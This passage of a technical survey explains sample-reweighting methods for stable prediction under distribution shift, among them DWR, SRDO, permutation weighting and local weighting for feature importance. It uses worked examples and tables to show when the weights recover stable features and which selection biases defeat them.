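If the features are mutually independent and have mean zero, then $\mathbb{E}[V g(S)]=\mathbb{E}[V]\,\mathbb{E}[g(S)]=0$ for any $g$, and $\mathbb{E}[VS]=0$. Both sources of error in $\hat\beta_V$ disappear, even though the analyst knows neither $g$ nor which features belong to $V$. Kuang and colleagues therefore look for weights that make the features independent in the weighted sample, a method called Decorrelated Weighting Regression (DWR).

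They start from a known criterion. Under certain conditions, two features are independent if $\mathbb{E}[X_j^aX_k^b]=\mathbb{E}[X_j^a]\,\mathbb{E}[X_k^b]$ for all positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$. No finite set of weights can meet infinitely many conditions, so DWR keeps only the one with $a=b=1$. Its penalty is

$$L_B(W)=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\left\|\frac{X_j^\top\Sigma_W X_{-j}}{n}-\frac{X_j^\top W}{n}\cdot\frac{X_{-j}^\top W}{n}\right\|_2^2,$$

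where $\Sigma_W$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights. If the weights average to one, each entry inside the norm is the weighted covariance of two features, so $L_B$ is the sum of all squared weighted covariances, with each pair counted twice. The causal regulariser of 2018 is similar, but it divides each covariance by a weighted variance and requires binary features. Without that division, an optimiser can also lower the penalty by concentrating the weight on samples that resemble one another, which shrinks variances and covariances alike. DWR needs limits on the weights partly for this reason.

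Weights that bring the penalty to zero do exist in large samples. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of features, $L_B$ tends to zero with probability 1 under

$$W_i^\star=\frac{\prod_{j=1}^{p}\hat f(x_{ij})}{\hat f(x_{i1},\dots,x_{ip})}.$$

The numerator is the product of the features' estimated marginal densities, and the denominator is their estimated joint density. A sample gets a large weight if its combination of values is rarer than it would be if the features were independent. The weights $1/P(x)$ from the theory of global balancing make all combinations equally common, whereas $W^\star$ keeps each feature's marginal distribution and removes only the dependence between features. In the limit, $W^\star$ makes the features mutually independent, which is more than $L_B=0$ requires.

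Estimating a joint density for ten or more features takes a very large sample, so DWR searches for weights numerically. Many sets of weights can make $L_B$ zero, so Kuang and colleagues add the penalties $\frac{\lambda_3}{n}\sum_iW_i^2$ and $\lambda_4\bigl(\frac1n\sum_iW_i-1\bigr)^2$ to single out one. They prove that the minimum is then unique if the features are bounded, $\lambda_3n$ is much larger than $p^2+\lambda_4$, and $p^2$ is much larger than both $\lambda_3$ and $\lambda_4$. With 2,000 samples and 10 features, these conditions require $\lambda_3$ to be well above 0.05 and well below 100.

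The full method estimates weights and coefficients together:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{W,\beta}\;&\sum_{i=1}^{n}W_i\,(Y_i-X_i\beta)^2\\
\text{subject to}\;\;&L_B(W)<\lambda_2,\quad \|\beta\|_1<\lambda_1,\quad \tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_iW_i^2<\lambda_3,\\
&\bigl(\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_iW_i-1\bigr)^2<\lambda_4,\quad W\ge0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The bounds on the coefficients and weights serve the same purposes as the corresponding penalties in CRLR. The algorithm starts with every weight at 1 and every coefficient at 0, then alternates between updating $W$ and $\beta$, as CRLR does. Each round takes about as much computation as a round of CRLR.

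### Results on simulated data

Kuang and colleagues tested DWR on simulated data with a known outcome model. When there are ten features, five are stable and five are unstable. Neighbouring stable features are slightly correlated, while the unstable ones are independent normal variables. In the main setting, the outcome is the sum of a linear function of the stable features, the product $S_1S_2S_3$ and noise, and the regression omits the product.

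The selection step creates the misleading correlation using only one of the unstable features, $V_5$. It keeps each sample with probability $|r|^{-5D}$, where $r$ is the bias rate, $D=|f(S)-\operatorname{sign}(r)V_5|$ and $f(S)$ is the expected outcome. At $r=1.7$, it always keeps a sample whose $V_5$ equals $f(S)$, and it keeps one whose $V_5$ is a unit away about 7 per cent of the time. A negative $r$ reverses the sign of the correlation. Because selection depends only on $S$ and $V$, it produces pure covariate shift. The training data have one bias rate, and the test environments cover rates from $-3$ to $-1$ and from 1 to 3.

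The results below are for 2,000 training samples and a training bias rate of 1.7. Each coefficient error is the sum of the absolute errors over the five features of one kind.

| | Least squares | Lasso | Ridge | DWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient error, stable features | 0.887 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 0.581 |
| Coefficient error, unstable features | 0.332 | 0.334 | 0.335 | 0.077 |
| Average error | 0.514 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.473 |
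| Stability error | 0.090 | 0.092 | 0.103 | 0.012 |

Compared with least squares, DWR reduces the stability error by 87 per cent and the average error by 8 per cent. Ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, and the lasso do slightly worse than least squares. Kuang and colleagues explain that the lasso drops some of the stable features, so the model omits even more than it already did.

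Results under different settings support the derivation. When the sample size rises from 1,000 to 4,000, the stability error of least squares goes from 0.084 to 0.104, as expected if the error comes from a missing term and not from a shortage of data. When the training bias rate rises from 1.5 to 2.0, the stability error of least squares increases from 0.058 to 0.144, while that of DWR stays at about 0.01.

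DWR performs worse with more features. At a bias rate of 1.5 and 2,000 samples, its stability error rises from 0.010 with 10 features to 0.073 with 40, compared with 0.138 for least squares. With 40 features, 20 of which are unstable, its total coefficient error on the unstable features is 0.606, only slightly better than the 0.661 of least squares. DWR has to decorrelate 780 pairs of features in this case. According to *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022), the DWR penalty is difficult to bring close to zero unless the samples greatly outnumber the features.

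DWR also has higher error than ordinary regression when the test data resemble the training data. When the test bias rate was above 1.3, $V_5$ correlated with the outcome much as it had in training, and the baselines had lower errors because $V_5$ was still a useful substitute for the missing product. DWR was far better when the rate was below $-1.3$. The same pattern appeared in a test on air-quality records. The gain in average error therefore depends on how many test environments reverse the training correlation, and the bias rates tested here are symmetric around zero. An analyst who expects mild shifts in one direction could do better without the weights.

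It remains odd that DWR worked so well, because its penalty removes the correlation between $V$ and $S$, while the derivation requires removing the correlation between $V$ and $g(S)$ too. Kuang and colleagues have a theoretical result for the first and rely on experiments for the second. In their weighted data, the correlation between $V_5$ and the omitted product fell substantially. The selection step plausibly explains why. It ties $V_5$ to the whole of $f(S)$, which contains both the linear part and the product. Samples in which $V_5$ disagrees with the linear part tend to disagree with $f(S)$ as a whole, so giving them more weight weakens both correlations. This would not happen if the bias tied $V$ to the product alone.

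### Uncorrelated, pairwise independent, mutually independent

The example with $S_1S_2$ has such a bias. The features $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ are uncorrelated and, because they are binary, pairwise independent. DWR's decorrelation penalty is therefore already zero with equal weights, which also minimise the penalty on squared weights. The decorrelation step changes nothing, and $V$ keeps its coefficient of 0.6. Adding every higher power of the features to the penalty would make no difference, because those conditions also involve only two features at a time.

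Three conditions that are easy to confuse come apart here. Each protects against a larger class of omitted terms than the one above it.

| Condition on the weighted features | Definition | Omitted terms for which $V$ gets no weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | $\operatorname{Cov}_W(X_j,X_k)=0$ for every pair | Linear functions of $S$ |
| Pairwise independent | $P_W(x_j,x_k)=P_W(x_j)P_W(x_k)$ for every pair | Sums of functions of single features, such as $S_1^2+e^{S_2}$ |
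| Mutually independent | $P_W(x_1,\dots,x_p)=\prod_jP_W(x_j)$ | Any function of $S$, including interactions |

Uncorrelated features can still be dependent. Suppose $S$ takes the values $-1$, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and $V$ is 1 more often when $S$ is not zero. $V$ and $S$ are uncorrelated because $V$ is equally likely to be 1 when $S=-1$ and when $S=1$. But if the regression omits a term in $S^2$, $V$ acts as a substitute for it. Adding squares to the covariance penalty would remove this link. It would not help if the omitted term were $S_1S_2$, because the dependence then appears only when $V$, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are considered together.

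Weights that make $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ mutually independent do solve the $S_1S_2$ example. Each of the four combinations with $V=S_1S_2$ has a probability of 0.2, and each of the other four has 0.05. Under independence, all eight would have 0.125. Dividing the probability under independence by the actual probability gives weights of $0.125/0.2=0.625$ and $0.125/0.05=2.5$. In the weighted sample, $V$ agrees with $S_1S_2$ half the time, so its coefficient is zero and the mean squared error is 1 at every level of agreement. The weighting reduces the effective sample size to 64 per cent of the original.

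DWR's joint optimisation can even make matters worse in this example. Moving weight from the samples with $V=-S_1S_2$ evenly onto the others keeps every pair of features independent, so $L_B$ stays at zero, but it also makes $V$ a better substitute for the interaction, so the weighted loss falls. If the samples with $V=S_1S_2$ get all the weight, the regression gives $V$ a coefficient of 1 and fits them perfectly. Each of those samples then has a weight of 1.25, and the mean squared weight is also 1.25, so this solution is feasible for any $\lambda_3$ above 1.25 as long as $\lambda_1$ allows the coefficients. When the agreement falls to 0.2, this predictor has an error of 3.2, against 2.08 for ordinary least squares. Learning the weights from the features alone avoids this, although the decorrelation penalty would still leave $V$ with a coefficient of 0.6.

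Adding products of features to the table would help here, as it does in global balancing. With a column for $S_1S_2$, the weights could target its covariance of 0.6 with $V$. But an analyst who thinks of that column could also add it to the regression, which would then be correctly specified. Both remedies are harder with many features. Ten features have 45 pairwise products, and a table with all 55 columns has 1,485 pairs to decorrelate.

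### Collinearity

Shen, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting*, reach the problem of correlated features from another direction. They do not divide the features into stable and unstable ones. They write the outcome as

$$y=x^\top\bar\beta+\bar\beta_0+b(x)+\epsilon,\qquad |b(x)|\le\delta,$$

and assume that the linear part is the same everywhere, while $b(x)$, the misspecification error, is small but may change. A predictor that recovered $\bar\beta$ would be off by at most about $\delta$ in any population. The danger is that a small $b(x)$ leads to a large error in the estimated coefficients.

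Let $\gamma^2$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, that is, the variance of the data in the direction where they vary least. Shen and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data,

$$\|\hat\beta-\bar\beta\|_2\le\frac{2\delta}{\gamma}+\delta .$$

The slope part of this error is at most $\delta/\gamma$. For two standardised features with correlation $\rho$, the smallest eigenvalue is $1-\rho$, so the bound is $\delta$ when the features are uncorrelated, about $3.2\,\delta$ at a correlation of 0.9, and $10\,\delta$ at 0.99.

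If the numbers of rooms and bathrooms in houses nearly always rise together, the data provide little information about how prices change when one rises without the other. If a small misspecification error happens to follow the difference between them, the regression can fit it only with a large positive coefficient on one and a large negative coefficient on the other. Their contributions nearly cancel in training, but not in a town where houses have many rooms and few bathrooms.

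Reweighting can raise $\gamma$. Shen and colleagues show that suitable weights exist in large samples if the feature density is nowhere too high or too low relative to a uniform density. If the weights keep every correlation between standardised features below $\xi$, the smallest eigenvalue is at least $1-(p-1)\xi$. For ten features and $\xi=0.05$, this bound is 0.55, so the slope error is at most about $1.35\,\delta$.

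Plain decorrelation looks more adequate in this analysis than in the $S_1S_2$ example, but the two results are compatible. In the example, the features are uncorrelated, $\gamma=1$, and the omitted interaction has $\delta=1$. The bound therefore allows a slope error of 1, and the actual error is 0.6. Removing collinearity keeps a misspecification error from growing, but an unstable feature can still absorb the error at its original size.

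### Learning weights from shuffled columns

Shen and colleagues propose an algorithm called the Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator (SRDO), which aims at mutual independence, a stronger condition than their analysis requires.

1. Build an artificial table with as many rows as the real one. For each row, draw the value of every feature separately and at random from that feature's column. The columns keep their distributions but lose all dependence on one another.
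2. Label the artificial rows $Z=1$ and the real rows $Z=0$, and train a classifier to tell them apart.
3. Give each real row the weight $w(x)=P(Z=1\mid x)/P(Z=0\mid x)$, and divide by the average weight.

By Bayes' theorem, the ratio in the last step equals the density of $x$ in the artificial table divided by its density in the real one. These ratios are the ideal weights $W^\star$, and using a classifier avoids estimating $p+1$ densities separately. In the $S_1S_2$ example, a perfect classifier would assign a row with $V=S_1S_2$ a probability of $0.125/(0.125+0.2)\approx0.385$ of being artificial, which again gives a weight of 0.625. None of these steps uses the outcome.

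Near a given solution, the logistic loss behaves like a squared loss in which each sample has weight $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$, where $\tilde p$ is the predicted probability. For logistic regression, Shen and colleagues therefore divide the classifier's ratio by $\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$. This gives very large weights to samples with predictions close to 0 or 1, which they suggest leaving out. The weights then do depend on the outcomes, through the preliminary model that supplies $\tilde p$.

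The reweighting works only if the classifier can distinguish the real rows from the artificial ones. A logistic regression on $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$ cannot, because each feature has the same average in both tables. It would give every row a probability of one half and a weight of 1. Adding pairwise products wouldn't help, since their averages are also equal. Only the triple product $S_1S_2V$ differs, with an average of 0.6 among the real rows and 0 among the artificial ones. SRDO uses a small neural network, which can in principle learn such a pattern but may miss it in a limited sample with many features.

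Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019), in *Permutation Weighting*, make this dependence precise for estimating the effect of a single treatment. They shuffle only the treatment column and train a classifier in the same way. The classifier's loss function and input features determine which kind of balance the weights achieve, and several older balancing methods correspond to particular choices. Cross-validating the classifier shows which version estimates the weights best, without outcome data. They also average the weights over several shuffles, because a single shuffle may by chance leave some dependence between the treatment and the other characteristics.

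*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) applies their method to image models that first recognise human-readable concepts and then predict a label from them. If a user objects to a concept such as a beach background, permutation weighting makes that concept independent of the label by giving a waterbird on grass more weight than one on a beach. The user has to specify the unwanted concepts, whereas DWR and SRDO are designed for cases where nobody can identify them.

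Xu and colleagues prove that weights that make features mutually independent give unstable features a zero coefficient in the limit, whatever the form of $g$. They tested this by comparing DWR and SRDO on 10,000 simulated samples with five stable and five unstable features. They used each method to select five features, trained a neural network on these, and measured its error in ten environments. When the omitted term was a product of three features, both methods worked. When it was a small random neural network of the same three features, DWR failed to find the stable features under strong selection, and SRDO did much better. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that DWR removes only linear correlation.

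Shen and colleagues' simulation is harder to interpret. With 1,000 samples and ten features in pairs correlated at 0.9, SRDO lowered the average error from 1.476 to 1.225 and the stability error from 0.213 to 0.065. At a correlation of 0.5, the average error fell only from 1.173 to 1.141. With 500 samples, the average error no longer improved because the weights made the estimates noisier. But they define the misspecification term as $b(X)=Xv$, where $v$ is the eigenvector for $\gamma^2$. This term is linear in the features, so a linear model with coefficients $\bar\beta+v$ is correct. Weights that depend only on $X$ leave the expected coefficients of a correct model unchanged, yet they report a lower coefficient error with weights (2.762) than without (3.168) at 10,000 samples. Either the experiment generated $b$ differently or the gain has some other source.

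### Local weights for feature importance

Making all features independent with one set of weights is hard. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, make the task easier by treating one feature at a time. They want to know which features the outcome depends on, and the usual importance scores can mislead when features are correlated. In one of their simulations, $Y$ is the sum of $X_1$, $X_2$ and noise. These two features have a correlation of 0.5, and three irrelevant features each have a correlation of 0.8 with every other feature. A random forest, an average of many decision trees, ranks the irrelevant features highest because each is more strongly correlated with both $X_1$ and $X_2$ than those two are with each other.

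For a target feature $X_p$, the method (called losaw) weights each sample by

$$w^p(x)=\frac{P(x_p)}{P(x_p\mid x_{-p})},$$

which makes $X_p$ independent of all the other features jointly and leaves their dependence on one another alone. These are the stabilised propensity weights of causal inference, with $X_p$ as the treatment. For $V$ in the $S_1S_2$ example they are $0.5/0.8=0.625$ and $0.5/0.2=2.5$, the same as before, because $S_1$ and $S_2$ were already independent. Fröhlich and colleagues prove that, under such weights, the average outcome no longer varies with an irrelevant feature.

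Local weights can also reveal a relevant feature that correlation hides. In an example from the paper, two binary features agree in 80 per cent of cases, and the expected outcome is 0, $-3$, 5 and 2 for the combinations (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). The average outcome is 1 whether $X_2$ is 0 or 1, so $X_2$ looks irrelevant, although raising it always lowers the expected outcome by 3. After weighting, the average is 2.5 when $X_2=0$ and $-0.5$ when $X_2=1$. The weights can't reveal a feature that acts only through a balanced interaction. For example, if $Y=S_1S_2$ and both features are fair and independent, neither changes the average outcome by itself.

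In a random forest, losaw computes a separate set of weights for each candidate feature at each branching point, then splits on the feature with the largest relative reduction in weighted variance. Capping the largest weights keeps the effective sample size above a chosen share of the actual one, 25 per cent in the main simulations. In a simulation with 5,000 samples and 100 discrete features, only two features, which were correlated, were relevant. Losaw raised the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the relevant features rank above all others, from 0.417 to 0.999. The share of variance explained rose from 0.600 to 0.787 on test data with independent features and barely changed on data like the training sample. With 500 samples, the ranking did not improve.

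Neural networks benefited less. For each training batch, the method picks one feature at random, with probability proportional to the feature's current importance, and draws the batch using that feature's weights. The ranking of features improved slightly, but on test data with independent features the share of variance explained fell for two of the three outcome functions, in one case from 0.106 to 0.068. All these results come from simulations. For continuous features, losaw estimated the weights using linear regressions with normal errors. This suits the normally distributed features that Fröhlich and colleagues generated, but may suit real data less well.

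## What the weights recover, and which selection biases defeat them

Reweighting helps prediction only if the features that keep a nonzero coefficient are the ones that matter in other environments. Xu and colleagues work out when this is so by treating weighted regression as feature selection. Their theorems cover weights that depend only on the features and make the features mutually independent.

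### The minimal stable variable set

A set of features $S$ is a stable variable set if, in the training distribution,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X].$$

A set of features $S$ is a stable variable set if, once $S$ is known, the other features don't change the expected outcome. The full set of features always qualifies. A stable variable set is minimal if it contains no smaller one. For example, if records contain tumour stage, age, income and ward, but survival depends only on stage and age, the minimal stable variable set is stage and age.

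There is only one minimal set of features if every combination of feature values has positive probability, a condition that extends overlap to continuous features. Suppose there were two minimal sets. Changing a feature outside the first set wouldn't change the expected outcome, and neither would changing a feature outside the second. Since every combination can occur, the expected outcome could depend only on the features the two sets share, so neither set would be minimal. Without the condition, there can be more than one minimal set. For example, if the outcome depends on temperature and a table records it in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, either column will do, so there are two minimal sets.

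The definition uses only the training distribution, yet it identifies the right features for the test data. Under covariate shift, $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ is the same function in the training and test distributions, and this function minimises the squared error and, for a binary outcome, the cross-entropy. Xu and colleagues conclude that a learner able to approximate any conditional expectation can predict optimally on the test data from a given set of features if and only if that set is stable in training. Other losses may need other features. Absolute error, for example, is minimised by the conditional median. The theory also does not cover outcomes with more than two unordered classes, which have no expected value.

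A related concept from causal discovery is the Markov boundary, the smallest set of features that makes $Y$ independent of all the others. It has to account for the whole distribution of $Y$, whereas a stable variable set has to account only for the mean, so the minimal stable variable set is always part of the Markov boundary and may be smaller. In an example from Xu and colleagues, $Y$ equals $f(X_1)$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $g(X_2)$. The Markov boundary contains both features, but the minimal stable variable set contains only $X_1$. If $Y$ is the delay of a train, $X_1$ is enough to forecast the average delay, but estimating the chance of missing a connection also requires $X_2$. For binary outcomes the two sets are the same, because the mean determines the distribution.

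Most algorithms for finding the Markov boundary rely on conditional independence tests, which are known to be unreliable. Xu and colleagues suggest that reweighting could approximate the boundary without these tests.

### When weighted regression finds the set

With unlimited data, weighted least squares under any independence weights gives a coefficient of zero to every feature $X_i$ outside the minimal stable variable set. The expected outcome given all the features does not depend on $X_i$, and weighting preserves this because it leaves $P(Y\mid X)$ unchanged. In the weighted data, $X_i$ is independent of all the other features together, so it has zero covariance with the expected outcome, which is a function of those features alone. Its covariance with $Y$ is therefore also zero. Since the weighted features are independent, the coefficient of $X_i$ is $\operatorname{Cov}_w(X_i,Y)/\operatorname{Var}_w(X_i)$,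 which is zero.

For features inside the set, the result is weaker. Xu and colleagues claim that some independence weights give such a feature a nonzero coefficient, but not that the weights an algorithm finds will do so. Even this claim needs a small repair. Their definition of independence weights requires every feature to have a weighted mean of zero. If $Y=S_1S_2$, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}_w(S_1,Y)=\mathbb{E}_w[S_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}_w[S_2]=0$$

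under all such weights, although both features belong to the set. The proof does not impose the zero means, and the claim holds without them if the regression has an intercept. Weights that shift the mean of $S_2$ to 0.3, for example, give $S_1$ a coefficient of 0.3.

A clearly nonzero coefficient is good evidence that a feature belongs to the set, but a coefficient near zero is weak evidence that it doesn't, because a relevant feature can easily have one. For example, both very low and very high blood pressure raise mortality. If the curve and the distribution of blood pressure are roughly symmetric around the same point, the covariance between blood pressure and mortality is close to zero. SRDO aims to keep each feature's own distribution, so its weights would not break the symmetry. Xu and colleagues describe failures to detect a relevant feature as very rare, which may be true if only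 exact zeros count as failures.

Because the result concerns feature selection, the final predictor need not be linear. In the earlier example with $Y=S_1+S_2+S_1S_2$, the weighted linear regression has a mean squared error of 1 in every environment. A neural network trained on the two selected features could learn the product and reduce the error to zero.

Xu and colleagues used this two-stage approach in the simulation described earlier, where selection tied two of the five unstable features to the expected outcome. SRDO ranked the five stable features above the five unstable ones at all four selection strengths for which they list its ranking. When they varied how many of the top-ranked features the network received, the error across environments was lowest with only the five stable ones.

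### What limited data changes

In practice, the weights have to be estimated. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean square difference between the learned weights and the ideal ones, which average 1. Xu and colleagues bound the squared error of the coefficients by the sum of two main parts. The first comes from the finite sample, and it grows with the largest weight and shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the sample size. The second comes from the error in the weights and is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. More data reduce this second part only if they lead to better weights.

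The bound applies only if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\Lambda}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|X\|_2^4}},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the weighted covariance matrix. For $d$ features with values $+1$ and $-1$, independence weights give $\Lambda=1$, and the condition becomes $\varepsilon<1/d$. With ten features, the learned weights may differ from the ideal ones by less than 0.1.

Decorrelation can miss this target however large the sample. In the example with $S_1$, $S_2$ and $V$, the ideal weights are 0.625 and 2.5, but the decorrelation penalty is zero when all weights are 1. The difference is $\varepsilon=0.75$, well above the limit of one third.

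For the weights $1/P(x)$ of global balancing, Kuang and colleagues measured the damage from missing combinations of binary features. Let $\alpha$ be the largest difference that remains in the weighted mean of one feature between samples where another feature is 1 and samples where it is 0. If $m$ of the $2^p$ combinations never occur in the sample, and $m$ is at most $2^{p-2}$, then $\alpha$ can reach

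$$\frac{2^{p-2}}{2^{p-1}-m}-\frac12.$$

With ten features and 100 of the 1,024 combinations missing, the bound is about 0.12. With twenty features and 4,000 samples, it is 1, the largest value possible, so it guarantees nothing. Weights from numerical optimisation may still do much better, since they only have to balance pairs of features.

### Why a correct model needs no weights

As mentioned earlier, a correct model gains nothing from weights when data are unlimited. To see why, write $m(X)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$, and let $h$ be any prediction function. For any positive weights that depend on $X$ alone,

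$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(X)(Y-h(X))^2\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(X)\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\bigr]+\mathbb{E}\bigl[w(X)(m(X)-h(X))^2\bigr].$$

The first term is noise and doesn't depend on the model. The second term is zero when $h=m$, whatever the weights. If the model class contains $m$, all positive weights, including equal weights, therefore lead to the same predictor in the limit. Otherwise, the weights determine where the model fits closely.

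The same argument limits the benefit of the minimal stable variable set. The full list of features is also a stable variable set, so a flexible learner with enough data predicts equally well from either set. Xu and colleagues recommend the minimal set because the relations among features change between environments, but it helps only a learner that is misspecified or short of data. Their network had two hidden layers of five units each, and 10,000 biased samples were evidently not enough for it to learn to ignore the unstable features.

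### Are the selected features causes?

Shen and colleagues define causal variables as the direct causes of the outcome in a causal graph. The minimal stable variable set has a different definition, which concerns only prediction from the recorded features. The two sets coincide in the model that Xu and colleagues call typical,

$$Y=f(S)+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon \text{ independent of } X,$$

if one reads the equation as a description of how $Y$ comes about. The independence of $\epsilon$ is a strong assumption, which the earlier cases of hospice care and unrecorded smoking would violate. Both papers of 2018 likewise assume that the data contain all confounders.

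Suppose the records include stained fingers but not smoking. In an invented population, half the people smoke, 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of non-smokers have stained fingers, and a lung disease affects 20 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers. The disease rate is then 18.2 per cent among people with stained fingers and 3.8 per cent among the rest. Stained fingers belong to the minimal stable variable set, and independence weights will correctly preserve their coefficient, but removing the stains would not prevent the disease. The prediction may also fail to transfer. In a country where filters reduce staining to 60 per cent of smokers and other dyes raise it to 40 per cent of non-smokers, the disease rate is 12.8 per cent among people with stained fingers and 9.2 per cent among the rest.

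A real cause can also be absent from the set. Income, for example, is absent if it affects survival only through the stage of the tumour. Suppose 80 per cent of richer patients and 40 per cent of poorer patients get an early diagnosis, and that survival is 90 per cent after an early diagnosis and 50 per cent after a late one, regardless of income. Then 82 per cent of richer and 66 per cent of poorer patients survive. Income makes a difference of 16 percentage points but gets a coefficient of zero, because global balancing treats the stage as a confounder when it is a step on the path from income to survival. Balancing therefore removes an effect that matters to health policy.

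The coefficients can safely be interpreted as causal if no unrecorded variable affects both a feature and the outcome, no feature is an effect of the outcome, and inclusion in the sample does not depend on the outcome. Even then, they describe only direct effects on the mean, averaged over the weighted population. Prediction does not require a causal interpretation as long as $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]$ stays the same in other populations.

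### Selection on features, outcomes and unrecorded variables

Whether $P(Y\mid X)$ survives selection depends on what determines inclusion. Let $K=1$ if a unit enters the sample. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(y\mid x,K=1)=P(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(K=1\mid x,y)}{P(K=1\mid x)}.$$

If inclusion depends only on the recorded features, the fraction is 1 and the result is covariate shift. Independence weights can then remove the association between $V$ and the outcome, provided selection hasn't excluded any combination of features entirely.

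If inclusion depends only on the outcome, the fraction is no longer 1. For example, medical researchers often recruit every patient with a rare disease but only some healthy people. If they recruit one healthy person in ten, the odds of disease in the sample are ten times too high at every value of $x$, so a true risk of 1 per cent looks like 9 per cent. But $V$ still adds nothing once $S$ is known, because the factor is the same for every value of $V$. Knowing the recruitment rate is enough to correct the probabilities.

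The serious case is when inclusion in the sample depends on the outcome and $V$ together, because $V$ then helps predict the outcome even among units with the same $S$.

Selection on an unrecorded variable can have the same effect. Suppose a clinical trial enrols everyone who lives nearby but only the physically fit among those who live far away, and nobody records fitness. In the population, half the patients are fit at any distance, and survival is 90 per cent for fit patients and 50 per cent for the others, so distance is unrelated to survival. In the trial, 90 per cent of the distant patients survive, compared with 70 per cent of the nearby ones. The same enrolment rule would do no harm if fitness were unrelated to survival given the recorded features.

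| Inclusion depends on | Effect on $P(Y\mid X)$ in the sample | Can weights based on $X$ remove the influence of $V$? |
|---|---|---|
| Features only | None | Yes, if overlap remains |
| Outcome only | The odds change by one constant factor | Yes, but the probabilities remain wrong |
| Outcome and $V$ | $V$ becomes informative given $S$ | No |
| $V$ and an unrecorded cause of $Y$ | $V$ becomes informative given $S$ | No |

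### When the sample favours $V=Y$

Weights can fail when selection depends on both the outcome and $V$, as a small example shows. Let $S$ and $V$ be independent fair coins, with $P(Y=1\mid S=1)=0.9$ and $P(Y=1\mid S=0)=0.1$. The sampler keeps a unit with probability 0.8 if $V=Y$ and 0.2 otherwise. Of the units with $S=1$ and $V=1$, a fraction $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ have $Y=1$ and are kept, and a fraction $0.1\times0.2=0.02$ have $Y=0$ and are kept, so $P(Y=1)$ among the kept units is $0.72/0.74=0.973$. The other cells are calculated the same way.

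| $S$ | $V$ | $P(Y=1)$ in the population | $P(Y=1)$ in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.973 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.692 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.308 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.027 |

No weights based on $X$ can correct the last column. Two units in the same cell have the same features and get the same weight, so the share with $Y=1$ in that cell doesn't change. Weights of 1.25 for units with $V=Y$ and 5 for the rest would restore the population values, but they depend on the outcome, and the analyst would have to know which feature drove the selection. The joint optimisation in CRLR does let the outcome influence the weights, but it takes weight from the units with $V\ne Y$, which should get more.

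Some of the evidence for the method comes from simulations with this kind of selection. Shen and colleagues simulated data for CRLR by keeping a unit with probability $r$ if its noisy features equalled the outcome and $1-r$ otherwise. Kuang and colleagues used the same rule in one of their two 2018 simulation designs, but acknowledged that it violates their stability assumption and presented it as a hard test without guarantees. In their other design, inclusion depends on whether $V$ matches a combination of stable features, so the assumption holds. Both papers report more stable predictions than logistic regression. The later simulations of DWR, and those of Xu and colleagues, avoid the problem by basing selection on the expected outcome $f(S)$ instead of $Y$.

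A stable predictor exists under the rule $V=Y$. Among all kept units with $S=1$, the share with $Y=1$ is still 0.9, because the distortions at $V=1$ and $V=0$ cancel. A model that used only $S$ would be right at every bias rate. But $V$ also helps predict $Y$ in the training sample, so the learner has a good reason to use it as well.

Weights can still help because selection links $V$ to $Y$ in two ways. It favours units with $V=Y$, which creates a direct link. Since $Y$ depends on $S$, it also makes $V$ correlate with $S$. In the sample, $S=1$ in 74 per cent of the units with $V=1$ and 26 per cent of those with $V=0$. With both links, $Y=1$ in 80 per cent of the units with $V=1$ and 20 per cent of those with $V=0$, a gap of 0.6. Weights that make $S$ and $V$ independent reduce this gap to 0.28, which is the gap within each value of $S$. Kuang and colleagues explain their improvement similarly,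 saying that controlling for $S$ weakens the correlation between $V$ and the outcome.

However, a regression that includes $S$ already controls for it. In this sample, the expected outcome is exactly $0.027+0.665\,S+0.281\,V$, so with enough data a linear regression gives $V$ a coefficient of 0.281 with or without weights. The weights help only when the regression does not fully control for $S$, for instance because of a penalty. With both features standardised and the same penalty as in the four-cell example of global balancing, the weights reduce the coefficient of $V$ from about 0.13 to 0.09, though the correct value is zero.

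The 2018 simulations left ample room for such gains, because the outcome contained products of stable features that logistic regression omits and there were up to 80 features. Kuang and colleagues also found the largest improvements when the sample was small relative to the number of features, as one would expect if the weights mainly help a regression that controls for $S$ imperfectly.

### Starting from one known cause

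*Stable Prediction via Leveraging Seed Variable* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method designed for data selected on the outcome and non-causal features. It uses no weights to separate the features, but the analyst has to know one causal feature $C_0$, the seed. The method tests whether each other feature $X_i$ is independent of $C_0$ given $Y$, and classifies $X_i$ as causal if the two are dependent.

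The test uses the dependence that usually arises between two causes of the same outcome once the outcome is known. Let $C_0$ and $C_1$ be independent fair coins, and let $P(Y=1)$ be 0.9 if both are 1, 0.5 if exactly one is, and 0.1 if neither is. Among units with $Y=1$, $C_1$ is more likely to be 1 when $C_0=0$ (83 per cent) than when $C_0=1$ (64 per cent).

By contrast, in the sample that favours $V=Y$, the non-causal feature $V$ is independent of the seed $S$ given $Y$, because $V$ and $S$ are connected only through $Y$. Among kept units with $Y=1$, the share with $V=1$ is $0.72/0.90=0.8$ if $S=1$ and $0.08/0.10=0.8$ if $S=0$.

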